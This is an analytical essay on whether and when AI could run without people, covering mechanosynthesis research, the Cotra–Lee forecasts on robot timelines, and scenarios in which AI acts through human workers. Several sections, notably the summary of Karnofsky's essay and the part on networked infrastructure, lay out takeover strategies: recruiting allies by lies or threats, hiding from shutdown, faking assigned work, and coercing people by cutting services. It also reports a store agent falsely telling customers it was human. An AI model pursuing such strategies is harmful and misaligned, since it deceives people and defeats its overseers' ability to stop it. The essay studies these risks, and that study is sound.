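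The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are so hard to image at the atomic scale that the team couldn't have told whether a transfer had worked. titotal concluded that the field was fairly dead and that, at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away if they were possible at all.

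Commenters pointed out that at least two private companies were still trying. One may have been CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, it grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. In May 2026, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, including Freitas and Merkle, reported that they could put pairs of carbon atoms where they wanted.

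Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used silicon instead of diamond. Their tool is a single molecule that stands on three legs and holds up two carbon atoms, attached through a germanium atom. An iodine atom caps the carbon until the researchers knock it off with a voltage. A flat silicon chip coated with hydrogen sits above the tool, and they remove two hydrogen atoms from it so the carbon can bond there. Then they switch off the voltage and repeatedly lower the chip onto the tool, slightly further each time, until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the chip back, the bond to the germanium breaks and the carbon stays on the chip.

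This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team arranged nine pairs in an X and made short chains by joining more pairs to carbon already in place. The largest structure with a reported success rate for each step took four transfers, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. If the transfers are independent, about 70% of attempts at the whole structure would succeed.

The kind of "sticky finger" Smalley described can therefore release what it holds, in a vacuum and without an enzyme. This wasn't obvious in advance, because a simple calculation gave the two competing bonds almost the same strength, with the bond that had to break very slightly stronger. A fuller simulation, however, did reproduce the transfer.

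A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), illustrates how much the details matter. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers could rarely get beyond about five steps. When they replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs, it removed silicon in all 163 attempts. This matches what Drexler had told Smalley, that if a reaction gives the wrong product, one can change the conditions or the reactants.

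The list of reliable reactions is still short, and a nanofactory would need long sequences of them. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, the chance of completing a hundred in a row is less than one in a thousand, compared with about 95% at a ribosome's error rate. A ribosome also works in warm water and completes many steps a second, while the Ottawa team placed its carbon at four degrees above absolute zero and took a new image after each approach. The team has shown a preliminary way to remove a stray silicon atom, which is a start on correcting errors. But it has built patterns of a few atoms, not machines, using equipment that people made and maintain.

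So titotal was too quick to call the research dead, but most of the obstacles in the review remain, and nobody has a good way to estimate from them when molecular machines will arrive. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, which Drexler co-wrote, sensibly notes that people can calculate how such machines would behave but can only guess when they will arrive. The guesses have been poor. According to *Drexler's nanotech forecast*, Drexler expected assemblers within 30 years of 1986.

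### Redesigned cells instead of tiny gears

Some thoughtful sceptics object to Drexler's gears and conveyors but not to molecular machines in general. The physicist Richard Jones, in *The slow road to digital matter*, considers three explanations for the lack of progress. He rejects the first, that the American scientific establishment suppressed the idea, because it wouldn't explain why China hasn't done it. He finds it more plausible that Drexler's followers underestimated the practical difficulties, or that they learned the wrong lesson from biology.

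At the scale of a cell's machinery, random motion shakes everything, surfaces stick together, and water is so viscous that nothing coasts. Cells make use of these conditions. Their parts assemble themselves and change shape in ways that nothing in an ordinary factory does. Researchers who learned from this built molecular motors and structures made of folded DNA, as well as the particles that deliver messenger RNA vaccines. Jones argues that if Drexler's plan is wrong at this level, it isn't clear that AI will help.

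The statistician Cosma Shalizi found *Engines of Creation* convincing around 1990 but had stopped believing in it by 2004. In a July 2026 update to *Nanotechnology* (1995), he expects powerful molecular technology that will "resemble biology more than clockwork".

Jones's doubt about AI is a good objection to the idea that AI could speed up building Drexler's designs. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's view, because a superintelligence wouldn't have to keep to those designs. It could work with soft, wet machinery, as Jones recommends. Drexler himself expected to begin that way. *Drexler's nanotech software* notes that he regarded proteins as the first generation of nanotechnology and the rigid machines as the second.

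Smalley's objection that biology works in water, and so can't make many industrial materials, would apply to an AI that never got past its first, biological generation of tools. Algae can copy themselves because they make all their own parts. Today's AI runs on very pure silicon and metal wiring, which no cell produces. Brains prove that living tissue can compute, but they don't show how to move an existing AI into such tissue or how long it would take to grow enough of it.

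Yudkowsky's supporters also answer that his argument was never meant to depend on this example. He calls it a lower bound, and a superintelligence might think of something better. Readers of titotal's review debated this using the case of a saboteur on a ship. One thought that showing he couldn't blow up the boilers shouldn't make the passengers feel any safer, because he might find another way. Another replied that the passengers would surely be right to relax if the ten most plausible methods all failed, so the failure of one should reassure them somewhat. That seems correct, particularly when the failed method is the one that the person giving the warning has always chosen.

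### The quarrel over covalent bonds

Yudkowsky often tells general audiences that proteins are held together by "static cling", and that designed machines could use covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. He has spoken of "covalently bonded equivalents" of biology. titotal objected that biology is covalently bonded already. Every protein is a chain of atoms joined end to end by covalent bonds, and weaker forces, chiefly hydrogen bonds, help to hold the chain in its folded shape. Some proteins also have covalent links between the folds. The weak bonds are useful too, since an enzyme has to bind a molecule and then release it.

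In his reply on *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky said he had been explaining why flesh is weaker than diamond. A structure fails at its weakest joint, so one made of steel beams and sticky tape is only as strong as the tape. He admitted that bone didn't fit this explanation well, because its bonds are strong and its weakness comes mostly from its irregular structure.

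Yudkowsky had said the forces that hold proteins in shape were a hundred times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Physicists in the discussion accepted the general point but thought he had exaggerated it. One suggested that "glue" would be a fairer comparison than static cling, because hydrogen bonds hold ice together. Diamond is hard but brittle. On a standard measure of toughness, natural diamond scores about 2 and bone 2 to 4, or more once a crack begins to spread, though one engineered form of diamond scores above 26. The same physicist guessed that the best possible carbon composite would beat biology's strongest materials by a factor of less than ten. Yudkowsky conceded that he hadn't expected a diamond rod to break before a bone when struck.

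His wording was chemically wrong, and his mechanical point was right but less important than it sounded. The machines' strength matters to whether they could tear through living tissue, but it has little to do with whether an AI could manage without people, since algae are soft and grow without human help.

### Manufacturing first, with or without nanotechnology

During the same discussion, a reader suggested that Yudkowsky should talk about engineered pandemics, which people find easier to believe in than nanotechnology. He refused, writing that a superintelligence "needs its own manufacturing infrastructure" before it would make sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. Something that only killed a lot of people would not be enough. He had in mind repurposed algae that could build enough computing hardware to run the AI afterwards.

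On this point he agrees with people who think his nanotechnology is fantasy. Diamond machinery wouldn't automatically make an AI independent. The desktop factory described in Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* would need electricity, cooling and a supply of simple hydrocarbons. Another reader proposed that the AI could spare a small workforce and force those people to maintain the hardware while the AI built something new. If Cotra is right that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, a small workforce could keep only a small part of it running.

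The AI could also replace its human workers with ordinary robots. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists why nanotechnology is so convenient in these stories: it could stay hidden until the AI was ready, strike everywhere at once, run without people, grow in weeks, and provide better computers than today's chips. Only running without people is essential if the AI means to outlive humanity. The essay's scenario therefore has no nanotechnology and no vastly superhuman AI. An AI gains control of one country by working through human politicians, builds an industry there in which robots make robots, and attacks the rest of the world only when that industry can support it. Humanoid robots would operate machinery designed for people, and chip factories would be the hardest part.

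The essay allows about a year for building the robots, without showing the basis for that figure. It also says that the robot industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, which could be difficult to hide. The main disadvantage of doing without nanotechnology is that other countries could notice construction on that scale and bomb it.

Another participant thought the AI might not need so much. Most of the world economy feeds, houses, treats and entertains people, and an AI that had got rid of them could do without that activity. It would need to keep enough chips and power stations running until it could make new ones. Yudkowsky doubted that a moderately intelligent AI could revive a collapsed economy with the robots that existed at the time, though he thought a single well-directed algal cell would be enough. He expected a superintelligence could do it even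 with those robots. If so, his argument doesn't need nanotechnology, and the state of robotics matters most for AIs much less capable than the one he has in mind.

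## The dispute over when AI could maintain and copy itself

An AI much less capable than Yudkowsky's superintelligence would have to rely on ordinary robots and factories. How soon it could operate without people depends on how fast robots improve and how many of them companies build, and forecasters' estimates differ by decades. Cotra and Lee debated the timing on Twitter and then at length in a moderated conversation in 2026.

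Cotra had predicted that January that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten, by early 2036. Lee finds it implausible that self-sufficient AI will arrive within twenty years, and puts the chance below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives.

They disagree less about AI itself than these numbers suggest. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He also thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He mostly doubts whether the AI would have enough good robots.

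### Cotra's route to 2036

Cotra expects AI research to manage without people before AI production does. In her Planned Obsolescence essay on adequacy, parity and supremacy, she roughly estimates that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, and says she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it already had. Parity would take another couple of years. AI companies would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, and the faster progress would bring supremacy within one more year, or by about 2031.

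Her forecast for 2036 leaves about five years after that to spread AI through the production chain and build the actuators. Self-sufficiency would come well before supremacy in production, a much more extreme condition in which human involvement would worsen the results of mining, launching rockets or any other physical task with a measurable result.

The research half of this timetable may already be too slow. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, collected the reactions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his forecast for an AI able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The group gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist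 before 2028. thezvi worried that some people were overreacting and put the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at a little under half. None of this is evidence about robots, so Lee could accept most of it without changing his forecast much.

Cotra's predictions for 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, suggest how quickly she thinks the physical part might go. She gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year an AI would outdo the world's leading expert in every field, and a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI, which would probably require an AI about that capable. So if such an AI had appeared, she would have given it roughly even odds of becoming self-sufficient within months. It would have had to reorganise industrial production using the 10,000 or so humanoid robots that factories were making, or other existing machines. The year has almost ended without either kind of AI appearing, as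 she thought most likely. Even odds are surprisingly high for an AI with so few robots, and they make sense only if intelligence can make up for a severe shortage of them.

We can't tell from her record whether she is right about that. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in 2025 but underestimated AI companies' revenue, and her forecasts for software in 2026 soon looked too cautious. Lee has expected too much of robots.

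Cotra thinks humanoid robots need better brains more than better bodies. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands a year, but the robots aren't very useful yet. She expects their skills to broaden the way language models' skills did. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with different methods, but language models became able to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad mix of material. A driverless car is more general than an old factory robot, but it can still only drive. Cotra expects mining, construction and repair to need general-purpose robots, which could also handle unforeseen tasks.

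She also thinks a superintelligence might skip robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, much as Yudkowsky expects. She finds it hard to justify a very low probability for this. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but he thinks developing a new kind of technology could take decades. Aeroplanes are in some ways more sophisticated than birds, yet nobody is close to building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. A hand that heals after a cut may be just as hard to build from steel and plastic.

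### From remote work to machine work

Damon Binder, in a 2026 series on how fast an automated economy could grow, argues more fully that bodies are not the main obstacle. The argument concerns an AI that can do essentially all the work people do remotely, which Binder says current language models cannot. That includes a good deal of physical work, since people already operate robots, fly drones and perform surgery from a distance. To do all of it, an AI would need real-time control, spatial reasoning and the ability to learn as it went along. A person with those skills can usually operate unfamiliar controls passably within hours and proficiently within months, and Binder expects that such an AI could learn to operate most machines too.

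Binder then estimates how much of the work would still need a body, using American data on what industries buy from one another and what workers do. The modeled economy makes only robots, chips and whatever is needed to produce them, so it needs no waiters, teachers or lawyers. More than half of the tasks that its workers do today are unnecessary or could be done remotely. Another 6% consist of operating machines such as cars and cranes, and 8% consist of reading instruments or inspecting things. The remaining third require movement and hands. Half of that manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors and 18% is in maintenance and repair.

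Binder admits that no robot hand is as good as a human one, but doubts that this matters much. People could still do most jobs in mittens, though slowly and clumsily. People farm, weld and work in construction with hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch. A machine doesn't need a hand to use a hammer, because an engineer can attach the hammer to its arm.

This is a good argument that clever control can compensate for crude hardware, and it makes a humanlike hand look less essential. But it supports rapid growth and doesn't quite establish self-sufficiency. Binder guesses that today's machines would fail at a few per cent of tasks even with a very capable AI controlling them, particularly routing floppy cables and plugging in unseen connectors by feel. People could keep doing those jobs while the robots multiplied, but under Cotra's definition, those people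 are dead. Those tasks, scattered across every mine and power station, are close to what Lee expects people to be left with.

### Delivery robots and driverless cars

Six years before his conversation with Cotra, Lee went to George Mason University to see delivery robots from the company Starship. The wheeled boxes carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why. He doesn't think the hardware needed a major breakthrough. He suspects that the company had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that the business wasn't very profitable.

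Driverless cars also took longer than people expected. Lee says that ten years ago, software from Waymo, Google's sister company, handled 99% of cases correctly. Observers thought they could predict when it would reach 99.99%, but they were very bad at it. Waymo's cars now work, but it will take years before most taxis are driverless, because somebody has to build the cars and persuade regulators to allow them.

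Lee expects humanoid robots to take even longer. He thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots once somebody has a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, and he doesn't think anyone is close to that prototype. Robots can dance fairly easily, but they have trouble picking something up without crushing it. They also wear out. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

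Waymo went through two delays, and only the second, between a working service and mass use, is good evidence for Lee. The first, the long struggle to get from 99% to a working service, was mostly about software, so someone who expects AI to improve very quickly can reasonably expect the next such struggle to be shorter. Binder adds that Waymo is slow to enter new cities partly because it has to map each one and adapt its software, which a system with human-level intelligence wouldn't need to do. But the second delay has more to do with factories and permits, where a smarter driver helps less.

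Software may also be limited in how much it can learn before people start using it. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Cotra that AI could learn to handle unusual cases, but would often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations. That takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

Cotra replies in Planned Obsolescence that the AI industry, unlike the taxi business, faces little regulation, likes new technology and already automates as much of its own research as it can. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can take over that part of the work. For these reasons, she expects a delay of a couple of years at most.

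Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most. Automating office work doesn't require manufacturing robots, so a couple of years for mines and power stations looks optimistic, even if chip makers are unusually eager to automate.

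### Who would pay for the last 1%?

Lee's best argument is that companies could produce an enormous amount for a long time without ever having a financial reason to remove the last worker. For most tasks, a company can buy a simple machine that does 90% of the job and is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid robot. The company then needs a person only to put a box of parts next to the machine. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job this way, hire people for the rest and expand the whole operation.

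Cotra also bases her argument on profit, but she expects it to favour automation throughout chip production. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer they depend on, is preparing to make. Lee asked whether workers were what limited production. Replacing them would save their salaries, but he wasn't sure it would make the factories run much faster, and he assumed the factories had already automated most routine work. Cotra replied that the main benefit would be more factories. Clara Collier, the moderator, pointed out that plans to make chips in America keep running into a shortage of trained people.

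Chip rental prices support Cotra's claim about the incentive. 80,000 Hours reported in July 2026 that the cost of renting a 2022 Nvidia chip had risen by 50% since December, even though much better chips were available. But it also reported that the number of machines that print chips was growing by only 20% a year because they are so complex. At that rate, the number doubles in almost four years. If a shortage of these machines is what limits chip production, a chip factory would gain little by replacing its staff with AI. AI would have to help the companies that build the machines, and their suppliers.

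Cotra and Lee also disagree about how to interpret the growth in humanoid robots. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend, as people do with solar panels, once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once production takes off, but said this wouldn't show how often the robots would need repairs. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives another reason for caution, which is that production is still tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't do much useful work. Epoch AI still counts the trend as some evidence, since humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage.

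Even a steady trend wouldn't settle the dispute. If factories made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled their output annually, they would be making about ten million a year in ten years. That might be enough if Cotra is right that an AI civilisation of reasonable size needs millions of bodies, but not if it needs hundreds of millions, as Lee suggests.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An AI with enough robots would still need to know how to use them. Much of what keeps a factory running is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because they would lack what thousands of people in Taiwan know, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular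 fault.

Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning new things. When something unexpected happened, it could search the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Binder similarly argues that people pick up tacit knowledge in office jobs too, so an AI that had mastered remote work would have to be good at acquiring it. It could then copy what it learned in one factory to all the others.

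Constantin is still sceptical in *Rethinking AI*. She doesn't believe that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough information for an AI to invent hardware that works on the first try, although she admits she underrated the prospects for AI-trained industrial robots. Cotra's argument holds even if the first attempts fail, as long as the failures don't take too long.

Lee's example challenges Cotra's second answer more than her first. The people left behind in his story are intelligent, have excellent hands and can read the textbooks, yet he thinks they might still need decades. An AI would have to learn far faster than they could. But Lee's story removes every expert at once, whereas Cotra expects AI systems to have worked beside the experts for years. Much therefore depends on whether companies give AI that experience, including the obscure firms that supply the chip industry, where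 automation may be less profitable.

### The risk to an AI that killed everyone too soon

An AI that killed everyone would put itself in the situation in Lee's story. Yudkowsky has warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone falling over dead in the same second. In an essay about this warning, the research group AI Impacts argues that if that happened in a society like today's, the AI would probably be doomed too, because people run the power stations and GPUs need replacing after about five to seven years. Unless the AI had already tested every part of its supply chain, it could not be confident of rebuilding it, so killing everyone would risk its own survival.

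The essay considers several ways an AI might get around this problem. It might hope to work out the missing skills afterwards, but it couldn't know in advance that it would succeed. If it tested them first, people would have a good chance of noticing, since it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making semiconductors than whether it is lying about its aims. It could try to enslave or persuade the skilled workers it needed, but they are spread around the world and would be harder to control than a small group of its own choosing. An AI might also not care whether it survived. The essay argues that an AI with long-term goals would care, and that one without them would have less reason to seize power. It acknowledges that some people do commit murder-suicide, so some danger remains.

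A commenter complained that the essay never tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so missed obvious partial solutions. Nobody disputes that an AI would need people for some time, the commenter wrote, and the interesting question is how long. An AI could, for example, stockpile chips, run fewer copies of itself or spare some of the workers. None of these would remove the risk to the AI, but one that expected people to switch it off might accept considerable risk, so it would need less certainty than the essay requires.

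Another problem with the claim that people would notice the tests is that, if Cotra is right about profit, an AI wouldn't have to test anything in secret. Companies would hand it the mines and factories one by one and see how well it did. She suggests in Planned Obsolescence that people could watch for an AI taking steps towards self-sufficiency, which is sensible now but will be harder when automating everything is normal business. AI Impacts therefore gives a good reason to think that an AI which killed everyone in 2026 would soon fail too, but a much weaker reason to think the same of an AI that had been running the factories for years.

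### A forecast by chatbot

Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, published an even longer estimate than Lee's. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to survive without people, including self-repair, energy supply and self-replication. Yamakawa asked chatbots to rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 5, assuming different amounts of human help, and concluded that full independence would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, though human help could shorten this considerably.

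The figure of 100 years comes from the rating scale, not from a model of how the work would proceed. A rating of 5 meant that a problem might take over a century, so any technology with the top rating automatically got that timescale. Yamakawa matched the ratings to lengths of time only after an earlier round of the experiment. ChatGPT also helped draw up the list. Some of the hardest items on it concern ethics, which an AI wouldn't necessarily need to run a power station.

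The chatbots didn't agree either. For AI working alone on Earth, two of the five runs put many of the technologies a century or more away, while two others put nearly all of them between several decades and a century away. The fifth run reversed the pattern, with the technologies becoming easier as human help decreased, and easiest in space. All five runs used 2023-generation chatbots, and at least one had no information from after September 2021.

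Yamakawa warns readers not to trust these predictions much, but adds that human forecasts can also lack clear logic. They can, but Cotra and Lee give reasons that other people can check and dispute. The ratings add almost nothing to the case that AI is still far from maintaining and copying itself.

### Where the two sides part

Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty differ mostly because the two disagree about facts, and each has said what evidence would matter.

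- Do robots mainly need better brains or better bodies? Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle is cost, which tends to fall with experience.
- Will one system learn many kinds of physical work? Cotra would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.
- How soon will robots be cheap, durable and easy to repair? Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if the number of humanoids took off, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs.
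- Will companies automate the last 1% of each job? Lee regards humanoids as the best sign. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra would count any kind of machine that took over more of the AI production chain.
- How many bodies does that chain need, and how many of them have to be human? Lee doubts that a few thousand people could do the remaining work, because it is spread over so many places.
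- How much tacit knowledge will AI have picked up before it has to work alone, and how quickly could it learn the rest?
- How long would a superintelligence take to invent something that made robots unnecessary? Cotra thinks it might be quick, while Lee thinks it could take decades.

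## The view that AI could act through people and networks instead

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could do without people. Other writers think this is the wrong test of how much power an AI could have, because powerful people have rarely done their own physical work. A general, for example, doesn't dig the trenches. An AI in a similar position would need workers who did what it wanted, and it might get them by paying, persuading or deceiving them, years before any robot could do their jobs.

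### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky made this case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that AI could be dangerous without inventing technology nobody else can match, which is how most earlier writers had imagined a superintelligence winning. He assumes AI systems that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and no more. He then supposes that they are working together to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why, and asks whether they could succeed.

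Their first advantage would be numbers. Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first such AI can use the same computers to run many copies. Karnofsky, adapting figures from an earlier report by Cotra, assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the number of people who work at Google. Both figures are guesses about a machine that nobody had built, but even if each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, there would still be about three million copies.

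The copies would then earn money online, for example by trading or developing new technology, and use it to rent more computers. They would also look for ways to run on less computing power. Karnofsky thinks there could soon be billions of them.

Next the AIs would need somewhere to run that was safe from being switched off. They could use promises, threats or lies to recruit human allies, who could rent servers and buy property in their own names. Karnofsky calls such a place an "AI headquarters". The authorities would struggle to detect it, because on paper it would belong to people. Alternatively, the AIs could stay on a company's servers and fake the work they were supposed to be doing. Last, they would get factories, robots and weapons, which they might buy, build with the help of people who didn't know what they were for, or take over through software.

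In this account, AI gains power before it gets robots. Karnofsky also counts enslaving or confining humanity as defeat, and an AI could do either while people still ran the power stations.

He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. This helps show why an enemy without bodies could be dangerous, but it understates how vulnerable the AIs would be, because people on Earth couldn't reach the other planet but can walk into a data centre. The essay is also much more specific about recruiting allies than about building an arsenal, and it assumes that a huge number of copies can cooperate without giving the plan away.

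### Getting more work out of human hands

Recruits would be more useful to an AI if it could make them work better. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, estimates how much AI-directed human labour could add to physical output. The AI would advise each worker in real time, use recordings of their work to improve how whole factories run, and adjust the plans for large projects as they progressed.

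Acting through people would require better software but no new robots, so Forethought expects it to come before fully automated factories. It would involve a lot of people, including many who had lost desk jobs to AI. Forethought estimates that physical output would rise about tenfold.

| Factor | Rise in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2× | Studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and American labourers' pay, which runs from $13 to $26 an hour |
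| Better-run organisations | About 3× | Data suggesting that top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2× | A guess about how many people would move from desk jobs |

The three factors multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten. The first two rest on data showing that some workers and firms do much better than others, but the data don't show that an AI could close the gap by giving advice. The best firms may have better machines. They may also be productive partly because they employ the best workers, in which case multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice. Extra workers also need tools and materials. Tenfold therefore looks too high for the equipment that exists today, though even a doubling would be a large gain for an AI without robots.

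The estimate assumes that good instructions can largely make up for lack of skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 153 novices over eight weeks in a real laboratory. About half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the rest had the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In the pooled results, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered the novices or helped them considerably.

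Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement. The novices also had to decide what to ask, whereas Forethought imagines an AI that watches and speaks up without being asked. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) describes one such prototype, a headset that monitors someone doing a physical task, such as applying a tourniquet, and guides them through it. AI models have improved a great deal since the trial, so its result may not hold for current ones. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a beginner can carry out a procedure just because an AI can explain it.

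### A shop, a café and a market for errands

AI agents have already hired people, although mostly under close supervision. The startup Andon Labs tests agents by putting them in charge of real businesses. The first business, a vending machine at the offices of the AI company Anthropic, initially lost money. The agent told customers it was a human in a blue blazer and let them talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

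In spring 2026, the company gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000 and a credit card and told it to open a profitable shop in San Francisco. Within five minutes Luna had set up profiles on three websites and advertised for staff, according to a company post quoted in *AI hiring humans?* in The Indian Express. It interviewed applicants and hired two people. While looking for a painter it selected Afghanistan from a menu by mistake, but it did find contractors to paint the shop.

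Luna had more human help than this suggests. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon's staff helped sign the lease and get the permits, and that the company formally employs the shop workers. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find somebody at the last minute.

Luna was a very lenient boss. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and took no action for months. When Andon's researchers eventually prompted it to search its memory for the policy, Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and the researchers reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July, when Luna was running on a newer model, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded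 "no issue".

Luna also let an employee who was saving for a car work every day for a month. Andon's staff had to step in because local law forbids seven working days in a row, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026). After five months, the shop's bank balance had fallen to $61,186, NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports. One employee told the New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," as quoted in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

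Andon's café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages human baristas, has had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona's first orders, which included 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff explained this, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that were supposed to be fresh. AP (2026) reported that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

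Both businesses are small, and Andon set them up partly to find out where agents fail, so they are weak evidence of the most an AI could achieve. But they suggest that hiring people is easier than managing them. Mona needed baristas who would tell it what was in the kitchen and stop it from making mistakes. Workers who did exactly what they were told, because they were frightened or didn't care, would have been much less useful. An AI that relied on threats would lose some of this help, which also counts against the idea that it could run a complicated industry by force.

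An AI that only needs an errand done could use RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, one early listing offered $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and another asked someone to collect a package. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

There seems to be much less work than that number implies. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined listings found by searching the site and a smaller rival on 31 May. Of the 779 that offered real tasks, just under half involved doing something in the physical world. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and requesters had already cancelled 404. A WIRED reporter spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist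 rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He then took a job putting up flyers, but the flyers weren't ready when he arrived.

### Running a machine and repairing it

An AI could also do some physical things without hiring anyone, by controlling equipment that is already on a network. Software can adjust heating and cooling, open valves, lock doors, steer some vehicles, run factory machines and switch parts of a power grid. Karnofsky expects companies and armed forces to put AI in charge of many more machines, including robots and drones, because doing so will be useful. An AI could then use those machines without having to break into them.

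But software that can open a valve can't replace one that sticks. Similarly, the automatic controls at the Hong Kong data centre couldn't bleed the air out of the chillers. The café has the same limitation. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson says the company's businesses have no human decision-makers, but Fortune (2026) notes that they still employ people for the physical tasks the AI can't do.

Repair also requires diagnosing the fault, often from poor evidence. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026) notes that most demonstrations of AI agents built on language models have been in software or simulations, where feedback is clear and retrying is easy. In a physical process, measurements are noisy and incomplete, and a failed attempt can waste materials or hurt someone.

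Networked equipment is therefore much more useful for interrupting services than for keeping them running. An AI could demand people's cooperation by threatening to shut down a service they need. But carrying out the threat would be risky, because the AI's own computers depend on much of the same infrastructure and the AI would need people to repair the damage.

### Could people refuse?

The main objection to all these plans is that people could stop an AI that depends on them. Workers can strike, leave or do the job badly, and data centre operators can cut the power. Lee thinks a society run by AI in this way would need tens of millions of people, and the AI would have to keep most of them willing to work.

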